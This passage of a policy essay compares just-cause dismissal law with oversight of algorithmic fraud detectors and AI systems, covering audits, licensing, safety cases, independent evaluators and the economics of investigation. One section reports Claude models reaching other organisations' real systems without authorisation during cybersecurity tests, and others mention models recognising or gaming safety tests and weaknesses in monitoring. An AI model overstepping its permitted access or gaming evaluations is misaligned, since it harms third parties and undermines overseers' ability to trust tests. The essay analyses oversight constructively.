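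A model can also get worse after a good start, which engineers call drift. Huang and Grote explain that test results predict a model's performance only if the real cases resemble the test cases. Fraudsters change their methods, and an app update can alter the location records. If the error rate rose from 1% to 3%, an auditor who repeated the sample of 1,000 would expect to find thirty mistakes instead of ten.

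The choice of test cases matters. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) cites a study which reported that ChatGPT had become much worse at identifying prime numbers. An early version of that study tested only primes, and the model had mostly switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime", so it may never have been good at the task. An auditor who checked only closed accounts could make a similar mistake, because a fraud detector that flagged fewer people might look more accurate while missing more fraud.

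Sometimes the software predicts the wrong thing. Huang and Grote mention research by Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) on software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their needs, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise Black patients' share of the places from 17.7% to 46.5%. Patients who missed out didn't know they had been considered, so they had no reason to complain.

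### Whether individual rights are a distraction

Some scholars conclude from problems like these that individual rights are the wrong tool. *Slave to the Algorithm?* (Edwards and Veale, 2017) called the search for a right to an explanation "at best distracting". Edwards and Veale thought most people lacked the time, resources and expertise to use such a right. They put more hope in duties on organisations, such as assessing risks in advance and designing systems to protect people's data. A company could send every driver an accurate explanation and still run a bad detector, and a legislature that required those explanations might think it had solved the problem.

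Huang and Grote describe a division of labour that resembles public trust in science. Experts test, document and monitor the model, and everyone else is entitled to an assurance that the experts have done this properly. Ordinary people can't reasonably check a model's reliability themselves.

But that assurance doesn't help a driver the platform has wrongly excluded. An audit of 1,000 out of a million decisions has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including that driver's file. If the auditor accepts a 1% error rate, the system can pass the audit while the driver stays excluded.

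Individual complaints also bring in facts that an auditor wouldn't find in the file, such as that a cousin borrowed the phone. They can reveal patterns too. If someone outside the Post Office had counted the subpostmasters' complaints, Horizon's faults would probably have come out years earlier.

The critics are right about explanations that can't lead to a remedy, but their argument is much weaker against a right to have a wrong decision reversed. When a mistake costs somebody a few pounds, it may be enough to audit the system and repay everyone affected, but someone who loses their job because of a mistake should also have a hearing.

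### Permission before use

Malgieri and Pasquale would step in earlier than either an auditor or a complainant. They propose that high-risk AI systems should be unlawful until the developer has shown a licensing authority that they are acceptable. The developer would have the burden of proof on five requirements. For a fraud detector, these might come down to the following questions:

- Security: can anyone tamper with the location data?
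- Non-discrimination: does the detector wrongly flag some groups more often?
- Accuracy: what share of the drivers it flags have committed fraud?
- Appropriateness: is this a fair use of the data, given that people's work depends on it?
- Correctability: can the platform put one wrong record right?

Houston's teacher scores, which the school district couldn't correct one at a time, would have had trouble with the last question.

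Dutch dismissal law already works a little like this. Unless the worker agrees to leave, an employer generally needs permission from a state agency or a court before ending a permanent job. Malgieri and Pasquale would have the authority approve the software rather than each decision. That is more practical when there are a million decisions, but it can't settle whether a particular driver cheated.

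Malgieri and Pasquale argue that intervening after a system is released can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, which distressed many users who had come to depend on them. They think the authority was right to act, but that a check before release would have spared it from choosing between two harms. The example is less persuasive for a fraud detector, because drivers would not miss it if it were blocked.

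The EU's AI Act also requires checks before a high-risk system goes on sale, but developers of most employment software do the checks themselves. Malgieri and Pasquale, writing about the draft Act, wanted a public authority to decide and to publish at least a summary of the justification. They also thought the draft's list of high-risk systems was too rigid and the draft lacked a general principle of fairness.

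Deciding in advance is difficult because the best evidence about a system comes from using it. A fraud detector's results in one city may not hold in another where fraud is rarer. A platform could run the detector for three months without acting on its flags, while staff investigated a random sample of drivers. This would give the licensing authority figures from actual use, though the platform would lose some money to fraud in the meantime.

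Updates are harder to handle. If every change needed a new licence, drivers would have to wait for corrections as well as for risky new features, but without any new licensing the licence would soon describe software that nobody uses any more. The authority could require a new application when the developer retrains the model or puts it to a new use, and let the developer fix a broken date field without asking.

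Malgieri and Pasquale complain that regulators are short of staff, yet a licensing authority would need more experts. They suggest that licence fees could help pay for them. They would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, and mention a possible threshold of more than a million people affected. That would spare small firms, at least at first, but the number of people a system affects is a poor measure of how badly it harms them. The Post Office's errors ruined hundreds of people, and few thresholds set in the millions would have covered them.

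A platform with a licence might also use it as an excuse, telling every wronged driver that the government had approved its detector, just as it might cite an accuracy of 95%. The law should therefore give a licence no weight as evidence in an individual case. This fits Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal, which intends licensing to complement audits and lawsuits, not replace them.

Licensing seems most worthwhile where nobody can undo a mistake or where nobody outside the company will notice it. When a company wrongly closes an account, the account holder usually notices and the company can usually reopen it.

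### When there is no complainant

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own by running programs and using other software. Companies increasingly use them internally, and an agent may change code or copy files thousands of times a day. If an agent harms someone, that person gets no notice and may never find out.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

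Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. The search missed some transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August 2026 while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, and then found a fourth incident, from January. Preparing material for an outsider made the company check its facts, as writing a dismissal letter makes an employer do.

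Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

A random audit would have been almost useless here. If each incident took up one transcript, an auditor who read 1,000 of the 481 million would have had about a 1 in 120,000 chance of seeing any of them. Finding nothing wouldn't have been very reassuring either. When an auditor finds no problems in *n* random cases, a common rule of thumb gives the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

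highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 1,000 clean transcripts this is 0.3%, which would allow for more than 1.4 million incidents in 481 million transcripts. An overseer who worries about rare disasters has to search everything, as Anthropic did, and then rely on the search to find them. Anthropic's search looked for signs of internet access, so it wouldn't necessarily have found an agent damaging files on Anthropic's own network. Claude may also have missed incidents caused by other versions of Claude, because related models tend to make the same mistakes.

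A search also comes too late if the damage is permanent. A company whose agents could do serious harm needs to make its argument before it deploys them.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Each operator has to identify what could go wrong on its own installation and show that it has dealt with those hazards, so ticking off a list of approved equipment isn't enough.

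This is the nearest thing to just cause for decisions without a complainant, because it has most of the same parts.

| | Closing a driver's account | Letting AI agents work inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The driver took six fees dishonestly, and this justifies closure | The agents are very unlikely to cause serious harm in this use |
| Evidence | Trip logs, warnings, the driver's answer | Tests of what the agents can do, records of past behaviour, trials of the monitoring |
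| Burden of proof | The platform loses if it can't prove the fees | The company doesn't go ahead if it can't support the claim |
| Reviewer | An arbitrator or tribunal | Someone independent of the team that wants to go ahead |
| Remedy | The account and lost pay | Stopping, restricting or correcting the agents |

The right-hand column describes a good system, but AI companies have adopted only parts of it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which it trains one of its most capable models by rewarding success. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and thinks they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

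OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This ability to stop output corresponds to the remedy in dismissal law, because rejecting a safety case achieves little if nobody can stop the system.

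It matters who that reviewer is. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has since set out to rewrite, relied on an internal group of leaders to recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership could reject their recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the decisions. This arrangement resembles an employer's internal appeal process for dismissed workers.

The usual standard of proof doesn't carry over. "More likely than not" works tolerably well for dismissals because wrongly dismissing one worker and wrongly keeping another are harms of roughly similar size. If a company only had to show that a catastrophe was less likely than not, it could go ahead with a 40% chance of one. When the possible harm is much larger than the benefit, a rough rule is to go ahead only if:

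chance of harm < benefit ÷ harm

If the harm would be 10,000 times as large as the benefit, the chance of that harm has to be below 1 in 10,000. Nobody currently knows how to measure such a small chance for a new AI model, so the argument has to rest on several weaker pieces of evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, makes eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour in general, and which Anthropic doesn't know about, is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it, covering experience with earlier models, experiments in deliberately bad training, the training of these particular models, and tests of the finished ones. According to Anthropic, each of the four makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

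Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if each could be wrong without the others being wrong too. Suppose each of the four findings is five times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. If the findings are independent, together they are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times as likely. If all four depend on the assumption that models behave the same way in tests as elsewhere, the combined figure may be little more than five. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could weaken more than one of the four findings.

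Safety cases can also fail the way a pretext does. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. They had reached their conclusion before looking for reasons, much as an employer does when it searches a file for an excuse to dismiss someone.

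### A conclusion accepted on other grounds

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed on METR's behalf Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

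In a dismissal case, the outcome would depend largely on whether the employer had given the reason that convinced the reviewer. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so limited ability was at least part of its argument. A French judge must consider every reason in the dismissal letter and can uphold the dismissal on one good reason even if the others fail. Under that approach, Anthropic's conclusion would stand, but on a much narrower basis than the company had claimed.

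The narrower basis matters because it won't last. A shop may reasonably leave an untested employee alone with the safe as long as the employee doesn't know the combination. But not knowing it isn't evidence of honesty, and the shop loses that protection once the employee learns it. An overseer who accepts a safety case because the model isn't capable enough to cause harm should therefore limit the approval to that model and require a new case for the next one.

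An earlier review comes closer to breaking the rule against new reasons. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

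METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It changed its mind because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

In McKennon's case, a good reason the employer found later couldn't justify the original dismissal. By that standard, Anthropic hadn't justified its conclusion in February, and what it learned by May couldn't change that.

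It would be absurd, though, to make a company withdraw a model in May because its February argument was poor, if there is now good evidence that the model is safe. A tribunal looks back at whether an employer treated someone fairly, but an overseer also has to decide what should happen next, and ignoring recent evidence could make that decision worse. It is therefore sensible to give separate verdicts on whether the model may stay in use, judged on everything known today, and whether the company was entitled to start using it, judged only on what it knew then.

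The second verdict needs some consequence even when no harm followed. Otherwise a company that releases a model on weak evidence and is lucky is treated the same as one that did the work. Polkey's case offers a precedent, because under it the likely result of a fair procedure affects only the compensation. An overseer might let the company keep the model running but require it to submit its next safety case earlier, with outside reviewers involved before the decision.

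Something like this happened informally. METR published a review of the original February report and an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. Because both are public, readers can see which arguments Anthropic originally made. The Supreme Court made the SEC state its new reasons openly in a second order, but METR had no power to compel Anthropic.

### Who checks the case

Anthropic could veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They also describe the review as relatively lightweight, because they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. There is no sign that Anthropic abused its veto, but few people would trust a tribunal whose judgments the employer could suppress, even if it rarely did.

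The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. It argues that giving evaluators close access lets it be accountable for information it can't publish, some of which could help criminals or competitors.

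METR's next assessment, in November, showed the value and limits of this access. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But with access to extensive private data, it also thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Similarly, a platform would have something to explain if a reviewer agreed that a driver was harmless but found that the platform's own rules might have required an investigation.

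Outsiders can't easily check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could say that redactions had occurred, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. New York's proposed rules would similarly make platforms list the documents they withhold from drivers. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

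In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" such claims. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a safety test because it learned in training to game the test. Arbitrators, by contrast, have decided thousands of cases about theft and lateness, and they broadly agree on what counts as proof. Cotra thinks safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgments they can't inspect. Arbitration supports this, because "just cause" got much of its meaning from published awards that other arbitrators could read and reject.

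The burden of proof matters a great deal when the evidence is this uncertain. If the company has to prove that its model is safe, it must wait or restrict the model until it can make a better argument. If the overseer has to prove that the model is dangerous, the company can go ahead in nearly every case, because the overseer has no settled way to do so. For models that could do great harm, the company should have the burden, for the same reasons a platform should, even though this will sometimes delay a safe model.

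It also matters who picks the reviewer. A union and an employer choose an arbitrator together, so unions would soon stop agreeing to an arbitrator who always sided with employers. An evaluator invited by an AI company doesn't need the approval of an opposing party. OpenAI has backed two California bills, SB 813 on a system of independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Standards would help keep out incompetent auditors, but a company could still choose the most agreeable of the competent ones. A regulator could prevent that by assigning the evaluator. It could also send the unredacted evidence to a second evaluator whenever the first reached a conclusion that the public couldn't check.

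## What the duty costs and how decision makers avoid it

Independent evaluators, hearings, saved models and staff with half an hour to spend on each file all cost money. If they cost too much, a platform may find it cheaper to avoid the duty than to carry it out. Employers have faced the same choice for decades, and economists have measured some of the results.

### The case for employment at will

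The best-known defence of the American rule is the legal scholar Richard Epstein's *In Defense of the Contract at Will* (1984). It judges the rule by what both sides gain when they make the contract, not by how the rule looks after a dispute. A worker who has just lost a job would naturally like a hearing, but when they took the job, they might have preferred slightly higher pay or an employer more willing to take a chance on them.

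Epstein defends employment at will partly because it is cheap. Either side can leave without a lawyer, whereas under just cause an employer has to spend money proving its case even when it is right. He also thinks that reputation restrains employers. A firm that dismisses good people has to train replacements, and it frightens their colleagues, who may leave or want more pay to stay. He adds that tribunals make mistakes, since a manager may know who does no work but be unable to prove it to a stranger. Epstein objects to a law that imposes just cause on everyone, but not to employers and workers agreeing on it themselves.

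The cost argument applies fully to platforms, but the reputation argument doesn't. Warehouse workers notice when a good colleague has gone and can usually find out why. Drivers on an app rarely know each other, and a driver who hears that the platform removed someone for "fraud" can't tell whether to worry.

Epstein's starting point also assumes that workers know what they are agreeing to, but most apparently don't. *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2006) cites research by Pauline Kim, which found that as many as 89% of workers wrongly believed the law protected them against arbitrary dismissal. People won't bargain for protection they think they already have. Even well-informed workers might not get it, because the only employer to offer it would attract the applicants who most expected to need it.

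### The case for just cause

*In Defence of (Efficiently Administered) ‘Just Cause’ Dismissal Laws* gives two main reasons for protecting workers. People depend on a particular job for their social and psychological well-being as well as for pay, so dismissing them without good reason harms them needlessly. They also spend their working lives taking orders from people they didn't elect, and job security is a fair return for that. The article accepts that just cause may hurt people looking for work, reduce efficiency and limit employers' freedom, but argues that these effects are small except for small employers. Like Epstein, it argues that dismissal should be quick and cheap when the employer has a good reason.

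The point about well-being is probably weaker for a driver who has no colleagues to lose, but the point about taking orders is at least as strong, since a driver can't even argue with the app.

Hearings also produce information. The New York City Comptroller's *Open for Business* (2025) describes how Starbucks fired a Brooklyn worker for falsely logging a start time. The worker had arrived at 6:45, but company rules forbade opening the shop alone, and the next colleague arrived at 7:06. A program that compared the two times would have found 21 minutes of false pay, even though both times were correct. The city found that the firing broke its just-cause law for fast-food workers.

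A cheaper compromise would be to give severance pay to everyone who loses their job, whatever the reason. After four years in a job, severance averages 1.1 months' pay across OECD countries, on top of 1.3 months' notice. Nobody has to prove anything, which should appeal to people who distrust tribunals. But a driver earning $900 a week who was wrongly accused of fraud would get about $4,300, the same as one who had cheated, and would still have the allegation on file. PERI calls for severance pay as well as just cause, and that seems right for accusations of misconduct.

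### What happened to American jobs

From the 1970s onwards, courts in most American states made exceptions to employment at will, but in different years. Autor, Donohue and Schwab could therefore compare states that had just adopted an exception with states that had not. They used monthly surveys from 1978 to 1999 to measure how the share of working-age people with jobs changed from the two years before a ruling to the second and third years after it.

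The researchers looked at three exceptions to at-will employment. One stops employers from firing people for things like jury service. Another covers bad faith, such as firing a salesperson just before a large commission is due. The third, the implied-contract exception, holds employers to promises they have made indirectly, such as a staff handbook's statement that employees will be dismissed only for good cause. It is the closest of the three to just cause because it can protect a firm's entire workforce.

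Only the implied-contract exception had a clear effect, reducing employment by 0.8% to 1.7%. Wages didn't change noticeably. At first the losses were largest among women and less-educated workers, who change jobs often and so are affected first when hiring slows. Later the losses seemed to shift towards older and better-educated workers, though those estimates are less precise.

The effect disappeared after six or seven years. Autor and colleagues suggest that employers either found ways around the rule, such as by rewriting their handbooks, or realised that it would cost them less than they had feared. That fear may well explain much of the effect, since an earlier Californian study put the direct cost of wrongful-dismissal lawsuits at only about $100 per termination. A legislature could reduce the costs that come from such fear by making a new rule clear from the start, which the courts,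 working case by case, could not do.

Earlier economists had found anything from no effect to a loss several times as large, and Autor and colleagues didn't try to measure what workers gained. In *Do Employment Protections Reduce Productivity?*, Autor, Kerr and Kugler (2007) found that after courts adopted these protections, plants used more capital per worker and became less productive, as critics of just cause would expect. They also found strong growth in employment, which critics would not expect, and called their findings "suggestive but tentative".

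### New York's fast-food law

New York City's fast-food law is closer to what a platform would face. Since July 2021, employers have needed just cause to fire a worker who has been there for 30 days, or to cut that worker's hours by 15% or more. A manager who is unsure about a newcomer might keep them under employment at will, but under the new law might let them go before the 30 days are up.

Pickens and Sojourner tested for this in *Just Cause Protection Under Manager Discrimination* (2025), which they presented at the American Economic Association's January 2026 meeting. They compared restaurants in the city with restaurants in other counties and with other industries in New York, from 2018 to mid-2023. They weighted the comparison groups so that their combined trend before the law matched that of the city's restaurants.

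Their data are quarterly, so they couldn't count dismissals on day 29. Instead, they measured the share of new hires still working for the same employer two quarters later. This was about 45% before the law. In the model that fitted best, it fell by 1.4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 0.8. They found no clear evidence that the law made it harder to get past probation. Total employment didn't clearly change either.

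This is weaker reassurance than it sounds. The data include ordinary restaurants, and the law covered only about 30% of the workers counted. If the law affected only those workers, and they made up a similar share of new hires, an overall fall of 3.7 points would mean a fall of about 12 points among them. The study can't rule out a fall that large. The pandemic also hit New York's restaurants harder and for longer than most, which makes any comparison difficult.

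One result did point towards quicker dismissals. The share of workers under 35 who stayed fell by 1.9 percentage points relative to older workers, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 3.4. Younger people have shorter work histories, so managers who must decide within a month may be less willing to keep them. But this result could be chance, because Pickens and Sojourner tested several groups and the gap narrowed again in late 2022. They found no reliable sign that the law helped Black, Hispanic or female workers keep their jobs, which had been one of its main purposes. They mention poor enforcement as a possible reason.

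The New York City Comptroller, who wants just cause for all the city's employees, points out that fast-food jobs rose by 18% between the law's first quarter and the end of 2024. This shows that the law didn't destroy the industry, but it shows little else, because restaurants were recovering from the pandemic and the increase only brought employment back to roughly its earlier level.

### How employers adapt, and how platforms could

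The clearest evidence of avoidance is the timing of terminations. In Brazil, protection begins after three months, and *The Effects of Tenure-Dependent Employment Protection Legislation* (Arnold and Bernstein, 2021) found a spike in terminations just before that point. The law hardly changed the total number of terminations, so it mainly affected their timing. In France, an employer that unfairly dismisses someone with more than two years' service owes at least six months' salary. *The Detrimental Effect of Job Protection on Employment* (Cahuc, Malherbet and Prat, 2019) found that more jobs ended shortly before the two-year mark and fewer just after it.

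A platform could do this with little effort by rescoring every account on day 29 and closing any that scored above 20, even if its usual threshold was 40. But a regulator could easily catch this by asking for the number of closures by account age, which would spike at day 29.

Employers can also be pickier about whom they hire. The fall in employment that Autor and colleagues measured is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. A platform can do the same by running its fraud model at sign-up. If a rule forbids closing accounts because of a neighbourhood's fraud rate, the platform could reject applicants from that neighbourhood instead, and applicants seldom have a right to a reason. A ban on using such an input should therefore cover applications as well as closures, even if the other just-cause requirements apply only to closures.

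Employers can also avoid the duty by having someone else employ the worker. Autor (2003), in *Outsourcing at Will*, attributes as much as 20% of the growth of American temporary-help agencies between 1973 and 1995 to the decline of employment at will. By 1999 this amounted to 336,000 to 494,000 extra agency workers a day. PERI wants agency workers to have the same protection as everyone else. A platform could similarly deal only with fleet companies, which would hold the accounts and hire the drivers, and tell them which drivers it no longer wanted. The duty to give a reason should stay with whoever decides to exclude the driver.

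Some employers make a job so unpleasant that the worker resigns. British law can treat this as a dismissal if the employer has seriously broken the contract. A platform can push a driver out less visibly by offering less work, and the driver may never know that anyone made a decision. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Alex Wood and colleagues, which found that ranking systems steered work away from lower-rated freelancers and sometimes threatened their livelihoods, although their accounts stayed open. Because the study predates the current deactivation laws, it shows that platforms can deprive people of work, but not that they do so to avoid those laws.

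It is also hard to prove, because a worker may get less work when demand has fallen, clients want something else or the worker has changed their profile. Wang suggests that platforms should keep records linking each change in ranking or eligibility to its date, the type of job and the work available at the time. New York's fast-food law is a useful model because it treats a 15% cut in hours much like a dismissal. Drivers choose their own hours, so a rule for them would have to count offers per hour online. If one driver's offers fell from 4 an hour to 2.8 while those of similar drivers nearby fell from 4 to 3.8, the platform could attribute 5 percentage points of the driver's 30% drop to the market but would have to explain the other 25.

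The Amsterdam case involved both a vague label and nominal signatures. Employers do similar things when they call an unwanted worker's dismissal a "restructuring" or have a manager sign what someone else decided. One court case can't show how common this is among platforms. The counter-measures are those dismissal law already uses: a notice with dates and facts, and questions about what the signer actually did.

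Paper trails are a harder problem, because employers need them to show just cause. An employer that has already decided to dismiss someone can start recording every late arrival and have a convincing file six months later. This used to take a manager some effort, but a language model can write the warnings, the summary and the final notice in a minute, all in a fair and regretful tone. The experiments on hidden factors in hiring and lending suggest that such reasons could look sound even when something else determined the decision. They tested models rather than platforms, so they don't show that any platform does this deliberately.

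Suppose the platform's model writes a persuasive letter justifying the closure of our driver's account. A reviewer could test the letter by giving the model the files of ten drivers whom the platform kept and asking it to justify closing their accounts too. If those letters are just as persuasive, the first one shows only that the model writes well, and the reviewer should ignore it and look at the trip records.

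### Why a platform might not bother to investigate

Avoidance takes some planning. A platform can also simply close accounts without checking and pay the few people who win. Suppose a wrongful exclusion costs it $8,000 if the driver challenges it and wins. Only 5% of wronged drivers challenge, and 40% of those win. The expected cost of one wrongful exclusion is:

$8,000 × 5% × 40% = $160

The platform doesn't know in advance which exclusions are wrongful. If one in five is, the expected cost of each exclusion is a fifth of $160, or $32. Investigating a case properly costs $200. Even if the investigation caught every mistake, the platform would save $168 per case by skipping it.

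The platform skips investigations because the driver bears nearly all of the loss from a wrongful exclusion, even though investigating would be better overall. Investigating five cases costs $1,000 and prevents one wrongful exclusion. If that exclusion costs the driver roughly $8,000, the investigations are worth eight times their price.

Epstein would answer that the platform also loses a good driver. In this example, that would be enough if losing an innocent driver cost the platform more than $840 in profit, because $840 plus $160 is $1,000, and a fifth of that is $200. A platform short of drivers might lose that much, but one with a waiting list would lose almost nothing.

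The law can change this calculation in several ways. The platform will investigate once the expected cost of closing an account without checking is more than $200.

| Change in the law | Calculation | Expected cost per exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8,000 × 5% × 40% × 20% | $32 |
| The platform also pays $7,000 in legal fees when it loses | $15,000 × 5% × 40% × 20% | $60 |
| The same fees persuade lawyers to take more cases, and 20% of wronged drivers challenge | $15,000 × 20% × 40% × 20% | $240 |
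| A fixed penalty of $10,000 each time the platform loses | $18,000 × 5% × 40% × 20% | $72 |
| One claim covers every wronged driver | $8,000 × 100% × 40% × 20% | $640 |
| An inspector checks 5% of exclusions and fines the platform $5,000 for each one it didn't investigate | $32 + ($5,000 × 5%) | $282 |

Legal fees matter little as an extra expense for the platform, but they work if they bring in lawyers and so raise the number of challenges. A fixed penalty on its own would have to reach $42,000 per lost case, which would be a windfall for a few drivers and might lead platforms to take on fewer people. Group claims are powerful, but they only suit mistakes that affect many drivers, such as a faulty version of the app. Platforms' contracts often rule them out, which is why PERI wants workers to be able to sue despite arbitration clauses and class-action waivers.

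Inspection looks like the best option. It doesn't depend on a driver complaining or on the platform having got the case wrong, because the fine is for not checking. Honest platforms can also avoid the fine by doing the checks. The size of the fine matters, though, because at $500 the inspector would have to inspect about a third of all exclusions to have the same effect.

Enforcing the duty also requires paying inspectors. From 2021 to 2024, New York City recovered $185,900 in compensation and penalties for 48 workers under the fast-food law, in an industry with more than 60,000 jobs. Nobody knows how many unfair firings there were, but a restaurant owner could reasonably have thought the risk was small. In December 2025 the city announced a $38 million settlement with Starbucks covering more than 15,000 workers. It involved the city's wider scheduling rules, including those against cutting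 hours without just cause, so most of the money may have had little to do with firing. Still, a large employer is more likely to notice a settlement about 200 times what the city recovered in just-cause cases from 2021 to 2024.

### Secrets, cheats and weaker models

Besides the expense of investigating, a platform that gives reasons risks revealing how its fraud detector works. It may have spent millions on the detector, and a competitor would like to copy it. One driver's notice reveals very little, since it lists that driver's trips and the rule they broke. A union that collected 5,000 notices could learn much more, but mostly about which conduct gets an account closed, and the platform ought to tell drivers that anyway. The platform can show the weights and code to a reviewer in confidence.

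Gaming is a more serious problem. Wang notes that the EU's rules on how online platforms treat businesses require platforms to disclose the main factors in their rankings, but not details that would let people manipulate the results. That is a sensible line, and for fraud, just cause suggests disclosing the rule of conduct but not the threshold for investigation. A platform can publish the rule "do not take a cancellation fee unless you drove towards the passenger", because drivers have to obey it to avoid a penalty. But if it publishes "we look at anyone with ten cancellations a week", cheats will stop at nine. If 500 cheats each took nine $5 fees, that would cost $22,500 a week.

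The platform can therefore publish the grounds for closing an account and keep secret what triggers an investigation. A driver who cheated on twelve trips and receives a notice about six will still learn which six the platform missed. Changing the triggers from time to time and checking some drivers at random would make that knowledge less useful.

Finally, the duty can reduce accuracy. Suppose the detector catches 95 of every 100 cheats when it uses neighbourhood fraud rates and 90 when it doesn't. A rule against using those rates would leave five more cheats driving. If each takes $50 a week, the platform or its passengers would lose $13,000 a year. More random checks would catch some of the five, but those checks also cost money.

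But the accuracy of the final decisions also depends on what happens after the detector flags someone. The detector described earlier flagged 293 of 10,000 drivers, 198 of whom were innocent. Investigating all 293 at $200 each would cost $58,600, or just under $6 per driver on the platform. The final decisions would then be far more accurate than if the platform closed every flagged account, even if the detector itself became slightly worse.

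Even after an investigation, some guilty drivers will keep their accounts because the platform can't prove what they did, and critics of just cause are right to count this as a loss. The platform can still limit the damage without excluding anyone, for example by paying the cancellation fee only when its location records show that the car moved towards the passenger.
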